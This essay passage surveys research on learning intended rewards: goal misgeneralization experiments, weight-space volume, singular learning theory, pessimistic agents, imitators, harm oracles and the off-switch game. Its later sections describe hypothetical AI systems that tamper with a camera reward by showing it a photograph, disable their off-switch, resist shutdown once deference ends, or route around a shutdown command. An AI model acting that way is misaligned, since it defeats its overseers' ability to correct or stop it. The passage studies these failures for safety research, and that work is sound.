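Nobody has measured $\Delta$ for a realistic world model, but there is a limit to how large it can be. Given the clean-mug reward, the robot can construct the picture reward by applying the same rule to whatever the camera shows. If picking out the camera takes $a$ bits and the instruction to apply the rule takes $c$ bits, then

$$\Delta \le a + c.$$

This holds however simple the clean-mug reward is. As the robot finds more uses for its concept of the camera, $a$ falls, and so does the largest advantage the distal reward can have. Conversely, if the robot understands what it means for a picture to show something, it can construct the clean-mug reward from the picture reward in a few bits. So once the world model contains the mug, the camera and the relation between them, neither reward can take far more bits to state than the other. Very large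 odds in favor of either reward require a world model that lacks at least one of these.

When $\Delta$ is small, we can't tell from general theory which reward is shorter. Changing the language the learner writes its hypotheses in can change each length by a few bits, and a shift of 3 bits would turn odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the clean-mug reward into 2 to 1 against it. If $\Delta$ were 40, the same shift would hardly matter. Cohen accordingly treats his assumption about the prior as one that may hold for one agent and fail for another, depending on the environment and how people provide the reward.

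A small $\Delta$ also means that a little evidence can outweigh the prior. Suppose the owner of the robot that gives probability 4/9 to the clean-mug reward, and the rest to rewards for five links that all depend on the picture, covers the lens permanently. She then washes and stows ten more mugs. If she cared only about the picture or anything further down the channel, she would now act as she would under the all-zero reward. The ten demonstrations therefore favour the clean-mug reward by the same 2,000 to one, and its probability rises to 99.9%. If the robot had instead been learning from a reward signal that came through the camera, covering the lens would have refuted the clean-mug reward.

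## What has been measured in trained neural networks?

Nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify one reward rather than another in a neural network, but researchers can train networks and see what they learn. To test whether richer models make the intended function less probable, they would need training data that fit both the intended function and a rival. They would train many networks from different random starting weights, test them where the two functions disagree, and record the share that learned the intended one. They would then repeat the experiment with larger networks or richer inputs to see whether the share falls.

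We can't work out this share from theory alone. Friedl and colleagues also prove that when the same policies are best for two goals in every training situation, many training strategies may produce an agent with the wrong goal, but they don't show how often this happens.

Each setting of a network's weights computes some function. Researchers can estimate what share of the settings that fit the data compute the intended function, which takes less compute because it requires no training. This share can be treated as the intended function's posterior probability if training picks among the fitting settings more or less at random.

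### How much of weight space does each function fill?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training picks in this way. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same data and stopped each copy once it got every training example right. They recorded each copy's yes-or-no answers on a fixed set of test examples, treated each pattern of answers as a function, and counted how often each function came up. For comparison, they estimated how often each function would come up if someone drew weights at random and kept only the settings that fit the training data.

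The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several kinds of network, on tasks that included recognising handwritten digits and classifying film reviews. Functions that fit the training data equally well differed in probability by up to hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training usually produced one of a tiny fraction of them. These were mostly simple functions that also did well on the test examples. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had smaller effects, so the architecture seems to shape a network's prior more than the details of training do.

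A later paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), tested networks on a task small enough to count every possible labelling. Each input had seven yes-or-no features, so there were 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible labellings. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ of these agreed with the 64 examples used for training. A learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, like the robot with a uniform prior over labellings. The networks did much better than chance when the target labelling was simple.

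To find out why, Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and recorded the resulting functions. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by how far a compression algorithm could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The number of functions grows roughly as $2^K$, but the probability of each one fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, so each level of complexity had about the same total probability:

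$$2^K \times 2^{-K} = 1.$$

They then weakened the preference for simplicity by drawing the weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they had most of the probability, and the trained networks made many more mistakes on simple targets. So even an enormous advantage for each simple function may not be enough, because the advantage has to grow with the number of complex functions.

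They also came close to testing what happens when a learner gains hypotheses, by discarding every function above a complexity limit and then raising the limit step by step. For the learner that picks at random, errors on new inputs grew in proportion to the limit. For networks with the strong preference for simplicity, errors hardly changed once the limit had passed the complexity of the target, because the prior gave the added complex functions so little weight.

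The same preference for simple functions makes complicated targets harder to learn. The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the intended one, and they did poorly on very complex targets. The results on simple targets are therefore little reason to expect a network to learn a designer's wishes when those wishes have many exceptions.

Larger networks can represent too many functions to count. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead measure how far one trained network's weights can move in random directions before its predictions change by a small fixed amount. They use these distances to estimate the chance that randomly drawn weights would land in the surrounding region, where predictions stay within that amount of the original's. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31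 million weights, the chance is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

This number means little without the same estimate for a rival, whose region may be just as small. The estimated chance grows roughly as the allowed difference raised to the power of half the number of weights, so allowing a hundred times the difference makes the region of near copies about $10^{31{,}000{,}000}$ times as large. But if a rival with the same architecture follows the same pattern, its region grows by the same factor, so acceptable variants of this kind multiply only as fast as unacceptable ones and the odds between the two networks don't change.

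Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network ended up in a smaller region of weight space. This fits the idea that networks that generalise badly are rarer in weight space. However, the poisoned network had the larger region for much of training, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

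The comparison doesn't show whether "go to the coin" fills more of weight space than "go to the end of the level". Scherlis and Belrose also think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume. They don't know how accurate their volume estimates are.

### How can more data change the odds between equally good fits?

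Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how a Bayesian posterior over weights changes as data accumulate. Take a region of weight space whose best settings have an average loss of $L$ per data point. After $n$ data points, a setting with an average loss of $L + c$ has lost a further factor of $e^{-nc}$ compared with the best ones, so only settings with $c$ below about $1/n$ keep much of their weight. The volume of these settings shrinks in proportion to $c^\lambda$ as $c$ gets smaller. Putting $1/n$ in place of $c$ gives

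$$\text{posterior mass of the region} \approx e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda},$$

apart from constants and slower-growing factors.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ acts as an effective dimension. It equals half the number of weights if every change to the weights raises the loss quadratically, and it is smaller if some weights can vary freely. *Patterning* (2026) treats it as a measure of complexity that determines which of several equally good solutions the posterior favours.

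If two regions have the same loss but $\lambda$ is 10 in one and 12 in the other, the formula favours the simpler region by a factor of $n^2$, which is a million at $n = 1{,}000$ data points and a trillion at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. So if the constants made the odds even at 1,000 data points, the odds would be a million to one in favour of the simpler region at 1,000,000.

This is consistent with the rule that data can't change the odds between hypotheses that fit equally well, because the rule applies to individual settings of the weights, not to whole regions. Each region also contains settings that fit slightly worse than its best ones, and more data rule these out. The region with the larger $\lambda$ loses more of its volume this way. If every setting in both regions fits perfectly, as when a network only has to give the right yes-or-no answers, more data rule nothing out and the odds stay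 fixed.

More data of the same kind can therefore shift the odds between a shortcut and the intended function, even when both fit the data equally well. The odds move steadily towards whichever needs fewer effective parameters, which *You Are What You Eat* suggests might be the shortcut.

A simple rival can also lead for a while even though it fits worse. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes this for programs that a learner infers from examples: a wrong program with a small $\lambda$ may dominate the posterior until there are enough data. Ignoring the constants, the lead changes when

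$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{intended}} - \lambda_{\text{rival}}}{L_{\text{rival}} - L_{\text{intended}}}.$$

Suppose the intended function's $\lambda$ is larger by 2, and the rival's loss is 0.1 higher in 1% of training situations, which makes its average loss 0.001 higher. The intended function becomes more probable than the rival after about 20,000 data points. If their losses differ in only 0.1% of situations, this takes about 250,000 data points, and if they never differ, the intended function remains less probable however much data there is.

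Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the formula for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They also trained agents to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random. Then it headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and later it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret quickly fell and the estimated $\lambda$ quickly rose, as the theory predicts for a learner that starts with simpler but worse policies.

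The formula describes an ideal Bayesian posterior, but networks learn by gradient descent. *You Are What You Eat* says that gradient descent need not find the weights with the highest posterior probability. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. They used 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the end, then repeated the training with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often, and higher shares reduced the misses further.

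That was the smallest nonzero share they tried. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested much lower shares. They built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a rival between 0.001% and 10%.

| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of levels at which ordinary training worked |
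|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Reach the end of the level | Much better at 2%, the lowest share tested |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

A few informative levels may therefore not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why with a calculation. If no level is worth more than 1 point, an agent that always pursues the rival loses at most 1 point in each informative level and nothing in the others. When 1% of levels are informative, it loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops improving agents once they are within 0.01 points of the best, it may leave this agent unchanged.

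They also tried training methods that look for levels where the agent scores far below the best possible score and replay those levels more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were informative. One combination worked in all three games at every share of informative levels above zero, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. When the best possible scores were estimated from experience instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. All the methods need a reward signal that remains correct in the informative levels, which a designer may not have.

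How the training situations vary also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a version in which the coins could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and reports that agents trained this way went on to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues similarly placed the cheese in a maze at random within a region in one corner. Larger regions gave better results, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

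### Which of several cues does a network adopt?

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on pictures where the cues disagreed. Networks of three architectures, each trained from ten random starts, almost always classified the pictures by colour. In two of the three architectures, accuracy on the other cues was no better than chance. A designer who wanted a network to sort by shape would almost never have got one that did, even though shape predicted the label in every training example.

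The networks relied on size when colour varied at random in training, but making colour predict the label as well took almost all of the probability away from size. The number of candidate cues doesn't explain this, because adding a harder cue such as orientation would increase that number just as much as adding colour, but would have little effect. According to Scimeca and colleagues, the preferred cues have shorter descriptions, and the networks that use them fill far more of weight space.

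Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, again following colour rather than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour did. Both teams trained convolutional networks on images of mazes with the same algorithm, so which cue counts as simple evidently depends on details of the task, and it is hard to tell in advance which one a network will follow.

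Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Agents continued to value features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. If the intended goal is added late in training, an earlier goal may therefore still compete with it.

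A calculation of weight-space volume leaves out such effects of order because it depends only on where the weights can end up. But these effects may be modest, because Brown and Young's best model predicted the agents' choices only slightly better than a version that ignored the order of training.

### Do larger networks learn the intended goal less often?

No published experiment seems to have tested this question in isolation. The CoinRun experiment could be adapted to answer it by keeping the coin at the end of every training level, training many agents at each of several network sizes, and counting how many go for the coin when it is moved after training. A second series could keep the network size fixed and give the agents more detailed images.

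Some recent experiments vary network size but don't test which goal a network adopts when the data leave a choice. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), for example, trained networks of different sizes to move a simulated two-jointed arm to whichever of four goals the experimenters specified. Larger networks scored higher, contained more accurate implicit world models and had learned more that would help with new goals.

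*Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models with one, four and ten layers to recall facts, varied the diversity of the training contexts, and tested the models in unfamiliar contexts. When the training contexts had very little variety, recall failed at every depth. The deeper models mainly learned faster. If goals behave like facts, which nobody has established, a larger network would not make up for a lack of informative training situations.

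The evidence on wider networks that Belrose and Pope cite doesn't settle the matter either, since it comes from ordinary test examples. The results so far are compatible with scaling up either helping a network learn harder cues or making a shortcut easier to find.

### Does a trained network have a reward at all?

Alex Turner's objection that reward isn't what a trained agent wants is a more basic problem than the lack of experiments. Turner argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. The trained network need not represent that reward or any other, and may just have habits of the kind Belrose and Pope expect. In that case, there may be no fact about which reward function the network holds, so "the probability of the intended reward" would not refer to anything.

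CoinRun provides some support for this. The agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When they let agents pass through the wall, the agents that reached it kept going in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, so no single goal describes the whole network.

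Language models can be inconsistent in a similar way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but was also influenced by keys that had no use. The paper suggests this happened because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Other behaviour is more orderly than Turner's view might suggest. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object, assuming that the agent's choice between two objects depended only on the difference in their scores, as in the Boltzmann rule. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Training didn't require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects. A reward function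 can therefore summarise what a network does even if the network doesn't store one.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test for when such a summary is justified. It compares how well reward-pursuing models and arbitrary rules for choosing moves predict the agent's path. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent pursuing a reward, and about 7% for a wandering path. If the agent passes the test, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the rewards it appears to pursue.

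For an ordinary trained network, unlike the robot with the mug, we therefore have to ask about behaviour, specifically how often training produces a network that acts as the intended reward would require in the situations that matter. We can answer this by counting training runs or measuring volumes of weight space, without assuming that the network contains a reward.

The change also allows for networks whose behaviour no reward function describes well. For example, 20% of training runs might produce the intended behaviour, 30% might produce agents that consistently pursue a rival reward, and 50% might do neither. The intended reward would then have a low share, but most of the failures would be agents without a consistent goal rather than agents that competently pursue the wrong one.

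## How can a learner act well if the intended reward has little probability?

If the intended reward has a probability of 1%, a learner that simply maximises expected reward will mostly act on rival hypotheses about the reward. But a designer can build a learner whose behaviour still depends on the 1% hypothesis, for instance one that rejects a plan if it would be terrible under even one reasonably probable hypothesis, or one that asks a person before acting. The designer still needs some assurance that the probability won't fall so low that the learner ignores it.

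### A floor for the true hypothesis

A short description gives one kind of lower bound on a hypothesis's probability. For noisy data, a weaker lower bound applies to the hypothesis that generates the data, under any prior that gives that hypothesis nonzero probability.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds between the clean-mug and empty-table rewards, and the owner wants clean mugs. The inverse of the clean-mug reward's probability starts at 2. With probability 0.73 she washes the dirty mug, which raises the reward's probability to 0.73 and lowers the inverse to 1.37. With probability 0.27 she stows it by mistake, which lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the inverse to 3.70. On average the inverse is still

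$$0.73 \times 1.37 + 0.27 \times 3.70 = 2.$$

This isn't a coincidence. Let $h^*$ be the hypothesis that generates the data, $w$ its prior probability and $p_t$ its posterior after $t$ observations. If $P(x)$ is the probability the learner gives to the next observation, averaged over all its hypotheses, Bayes' rule multiplies $1/p_t$ by $P(x)/P(x \mid h^*)$. Since $x$ really comes from $h^*$, the expected result is

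$$\sum_x P(x \mid h^*)\,\frac{1}{p_t}\,\frac{P(x)}{P(x \mid h^*)} = \frac{1}{p_t}\sum_x P(x) \le \frac{1}{p_t},$$

where the sums run over the observations that $h^*$ allows. If $h^*$ allows everything the learner considers possible, the two sides are equal and the inverse is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present one. Otherwise it tends to fall, which is even better for $h^*$.

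Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever grows large. The inverse starts at $1/w$, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/(\delta w)$ is at most $\delta$. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain this with a share whose price never rises in expectation. If the price had more than a 5% chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that price.

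If the truth has prior probability $w$, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls to $\delta w$ or below is at most $\delta$. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.05 and $w$ is 1/100, the posterior stays above 0.0005 forever with at least 95% probability. If $w$ is 1/10,000, that bound drops to 0.000005. Going from 100 hypotheses to 10,000 under a uniform prior therefore lowers the bound a hundredfold. Adding longer hypotheses needn't lower it much if the prior favours short descriptions.

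The posterior probability of the true hypothesis is often far above this floor. Bengio and colleagues show that it almost surely approaches 1 if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two hypotheses predict the same distribution. But a learner whose actions affect what it sees next doesn't get independent draws, and in the general case no higher floor can be guaranteed.

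### What does the floor protect?

The floor protects whichever hypothesis generates the data. When the data are the owner's choices and the robot has the right model of how she chooses, that hypothesis includes the intended reward. The floor also protects the picture reward as long as that reward predicts the same choices.

If the learner's model of its owner is wrong, the true hypothesis may not be in the hypothesis space, and the theorem then gives no protection. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that for nearly all standard models of behaviour, a learner needs the correct discount factor and transition probabilities to be sure of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the available hypotheses that best predict the observations, but the rewards in those hypotheses may be unacceptable.

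When the data are a reward signal, the floor may keep the probability of a proximal hypothesis from falling too low. Cohen and colleagues expect the hypothesis about which key someone presses to eventually dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true.

A designer could avoid this by not sending a reward signal. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent never perceives its reward but can estimate it by experiment. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which metal each ball is, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. Experiments can also do harm. If the kitchen robot could only check for germs by wiping a used swab around the mug, it would have to check rarely, because each check could contaminate the mug.

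The essay proves that for a broad class of rewards, those defined by the observable consequences of the agent's actions, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average. If two states differ in reward but no experiment can distinguish them, the agent can't learn which to aim for. The designer still has to say which experiment measures what she wants.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

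The reinforcement learner in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, uses the floor to avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. The designer chooses a number $\beta$ just below 1. At each step, the learner lists its world models from the most to the least probable until their total probability passes $\beta$. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case value across these models.

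Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it has a mentor. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks for help when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

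Suppose there has never been a fire in the kitchen. The agent's hypotheses include the true world model, with prior $w$, and a twin that makes the same predictions until there is a fire and then predicts zero reward forever. The data can't distinguish the two before the first fire, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction $c$ of the true model's. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the floor keeps the true model's probability above $\delta w$, and therefore the twin's above $c\delta w$. If $1 - \beta \le c\delta w$, the list then always includes the twin, and any plan that starts a fire has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

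Cohen and Hutter's theorem puts the chance that the agent ever causes the first fire on its own at no more than

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{c\,w}.$$

A tie between two hypotheses keeps the agent safe here, although elsewhere such a tie keeps it from finding the intended reward. The designer doesn't have to describe fires or even think of them. But the twin has to be among the agent's hypotheses, so the check for whether the event has happened must fit within the time and memory allowed for the agent's world models.

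The agent maximises a reward signal, so the floor gives the intended reward no special protection. However, the same theorem applies to events such as holding a photograph up to the lens. If nobody has done this and the mentor never would, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to do it. This protection ends once someone has done it.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. They can't say how long this takes. A general environment may contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo, and these rule out a general limit on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. As $w$ falls, the designer has to bring $\beta$ closer to 1, which adds less probable models to the list and makes the agent more timid. No computer could run the fully general algorithm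 in a reasonable time.

Even extreme pessimism doesn't turn the agent into a copy of its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one worth 1 point and the other half a point. For any $\beta$, the agent almost surely ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. That is good in this example, but it means the theorem rules out unprecedented events without ensuring that the agent otherwise behaves normally.

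### Asking when the models disagree

A learner that only copies a person doesn't have to infer her reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator's policy. It considers a model only if the model's posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. The imitator's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

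Suppose the robot takes two models of the owner seriously. In one, she washes the mug with probability 0.73 and stows it with probability 0.27. In the other, the probabilities are swapped. The robot takes each action with the lowest probability that either model assigns to it, which is 0.27 for both, so it acts alone 54% of the time and asks 46% of the time. If both models assigned 0.73 to washing and 0.27 to stowing, it would never ask.

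The floor explains why the true model stays in the group. No group has probability greater than 1, so if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, a model whose probability never falls to $\delta w$ always has at least $\alpha$ times the probability of any group. The chance that the true model ever leaves the group is therefore at most $\alpha/w$. While the true model is in the group, a robot acting alone never gives an action more probability than the owner would.

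This suits a learner with many tied rewards. The clean-mug reward predicts the same behaviour in the old kitchen with or without the 30-point refund, so the robot doesn't need to ask about the tie there. When the washing machine arrives, the two versions predict different actions, and a robot that takes both seriously asks which one is intended.

If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $A$ actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

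$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le A\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

The sum is finite only if the questions become rare. But $\alpha$ has to shrink along with $w$, so the bound grows roughly as $1/w^4$. Cohen and colleagues call this growth a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

Their toy example went much better than the bound suggests. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator considers about half a million models of her. With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the bound is above $10^{42}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

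Watching the demonstrator for a while before acting can also help, because the posterior after that period becomes the new, higher $w$. If half the remaining models confidently predict the wrong action at each step, ten steps raise $w$ by a factor of about a thousand, but if each step rules out only a tiny fraction of the models, $w$ hardly rises.

Another theorem shows that a disaster of any severity that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator, as long as the true model stays in the group and the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The guarantee is considerably weaker for the imitator, because lowering the bound by much requires an enormous drop in the event's probability under the demonstrator. There is also no reason to expect the imitator to do better than the person it copies.

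### Checking a plan for harm

Bengio and colleagues keep the safety check separate from the agent. Their oracle estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The oracle's hypotheses, which they call theories, predict both the data and the probability of harm.

With independent data, the oracle can look for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, this theory almost surely predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

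Without independence, the floor gives a bound at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm never exceeds

$$\max_i \frac{P(i \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid i)}{\delta w},$$

where $i$ runs over the theories. This bound is often useless. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and $w$ is 1/100, the denominator is 0.0005, so a theory that has a probability of 0.1% and is certain of harm makes the bound 2, when no probability can exceed 1.

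A better version uses the imitator's rule, with $\alpha$ below $\delta w$, to choose which theories to consider. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory always remains in this set, so the highest harm estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm. A smaller $w$ no longer multiplies the estimate, but the oracle must include more theories, and any one of them can block an action.

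With a 5% allowance for failure, the three designs compare as follows.

| Design and cost | $w$ = 1/100 | $w$ = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent: probability its list must cover, if $c$ is 1/1,000 | 99.99995% | 99.9999995% |
| Imitator: bound on the sum of $\theta_t^3$, with two actions | $4 \times 10^{13}$ | $4 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Oracle: most theories in the set, if the top one has probability 10% | about 4,600 | about 460,000 |

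Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The expected reward of each arm depended on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine exploded if a single reward was too large. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine exploded often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the harm estimates over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem requires a very small $\alpha$ here, since a uniform prior over the 1,024 possible lists gives each a weight below 0.001.

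The oracle has the same problem as a learner with a camera. A theory that predicts recorded harm fits the data as well as one that predicts actual harm, and fits better if the records ever fail. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the period before the first failure, when the set very probably contains both theories if $\alpha$ is small enough. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

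### When is it worth asking?

The pessimistic designs give full weight to any hypothesis in their set, however improbable. An ordinary learner that maximises expected reward can also have a reason to ask, but that reason weakens as the intended reward becomes less probable.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off. A rational person who knows her own utility allows the plan only if it is good for her.

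Suppose the kitchen robot considers holding a photograph of a clean mug up to the lens. This is worth 1 point under the picture reward, which has a probability of 0.95, and −10 under the clean-mug reward, which has a probability of 0.05.

| Choice | Picture reward | Clean-mug reward | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold up the photograph | 1 | −10 | 0.45 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

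Waiting scores 0.5 points more than the next best option, even though the robot thinks the plan is probably fine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Now suppose the probability of the clean-mug reward has fallen to 0.05%. Waiting gains only 0.005 points, so the robot would skip the question if asking lowered its score by 0.01 points. The owner also has to be more reliable. If she makes the wrong decision equally often for good plans and bad ones, the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 34% when the probability was 5%.

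Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off when the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow a plan as its value rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A confident robot has a small $\sigma^2$, so it has little reason to wait for someone who makes mistakes. Sometimes this is right. For instance, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

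Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot needs enough uncertainty to defer, but not so much that it stops being useful.

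### When does deference end?

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers this a fundamental flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates his argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, but it can ask people and then carry on against their wishes, instead of letting them switch it off and learning from what they do next.

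On this view, a learner has a reason to defer only while it expects to learn something. Once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, it acts on the average of the rewards it still considers possible, as it would on a single fixed reward, even if it is still uncertain which one is right. It can also foresee this point and resist shutdown earlier to make sure it gets there.

Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, replied that the paperclip AI could exist only if its prior gave zero probability to every other kind of goal. An AI with a broad prior would move towards the right utility, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it was unsure. Staying switched on to gather information is also a plan, so the AI should propose it first unless the plan is certain to be harmless. If the prior excluded the exact utility but included one that differed by 0.1%, Russell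 thinks people would probably still do much better than on their own.

Yudkowsky expects a much larger error. He thinks any rule people now know how to write down would, after all that updating, lead to an average utility far from human values. If someone did find the right rule, people would have no need to switch off the resulting AI, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off or correct a mistake in the rule.

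For Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that no evidence can correct. Ties between rewards don't necessarily lead to such a model. The owner would respond differently to the photograph under the clean-mug reward than under the picture reward, so a robot that models her correctly can still learn from her when the difference matters. A robot can't learn this if it gives the intended reward probability zero, or if it has already settled the question using a wrong model of her.

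A single wrong sign can exclude the intended reward. In Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 point and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's error changes the minus to a plus. The faulty robot thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that option whatever the person says. If $\theta$ is 1, she loses 50 points.

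This happens 5% of the time and lowers the expected score by 2.5 points. Since she can never gain more than 2, the expected total is negative whatever she does. Letting her tell the robot to shut down before the loss doesn't help, because none of the rewards the robot considers makes shutting down better than carrying on. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot has the right posterior.

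Carey then makes the shutdown command override the robot's choice. The person can ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path, which gives an expected score of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky option by a route where the command doesn't work, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's expected reward, but fails if avoiding it brings any gain.

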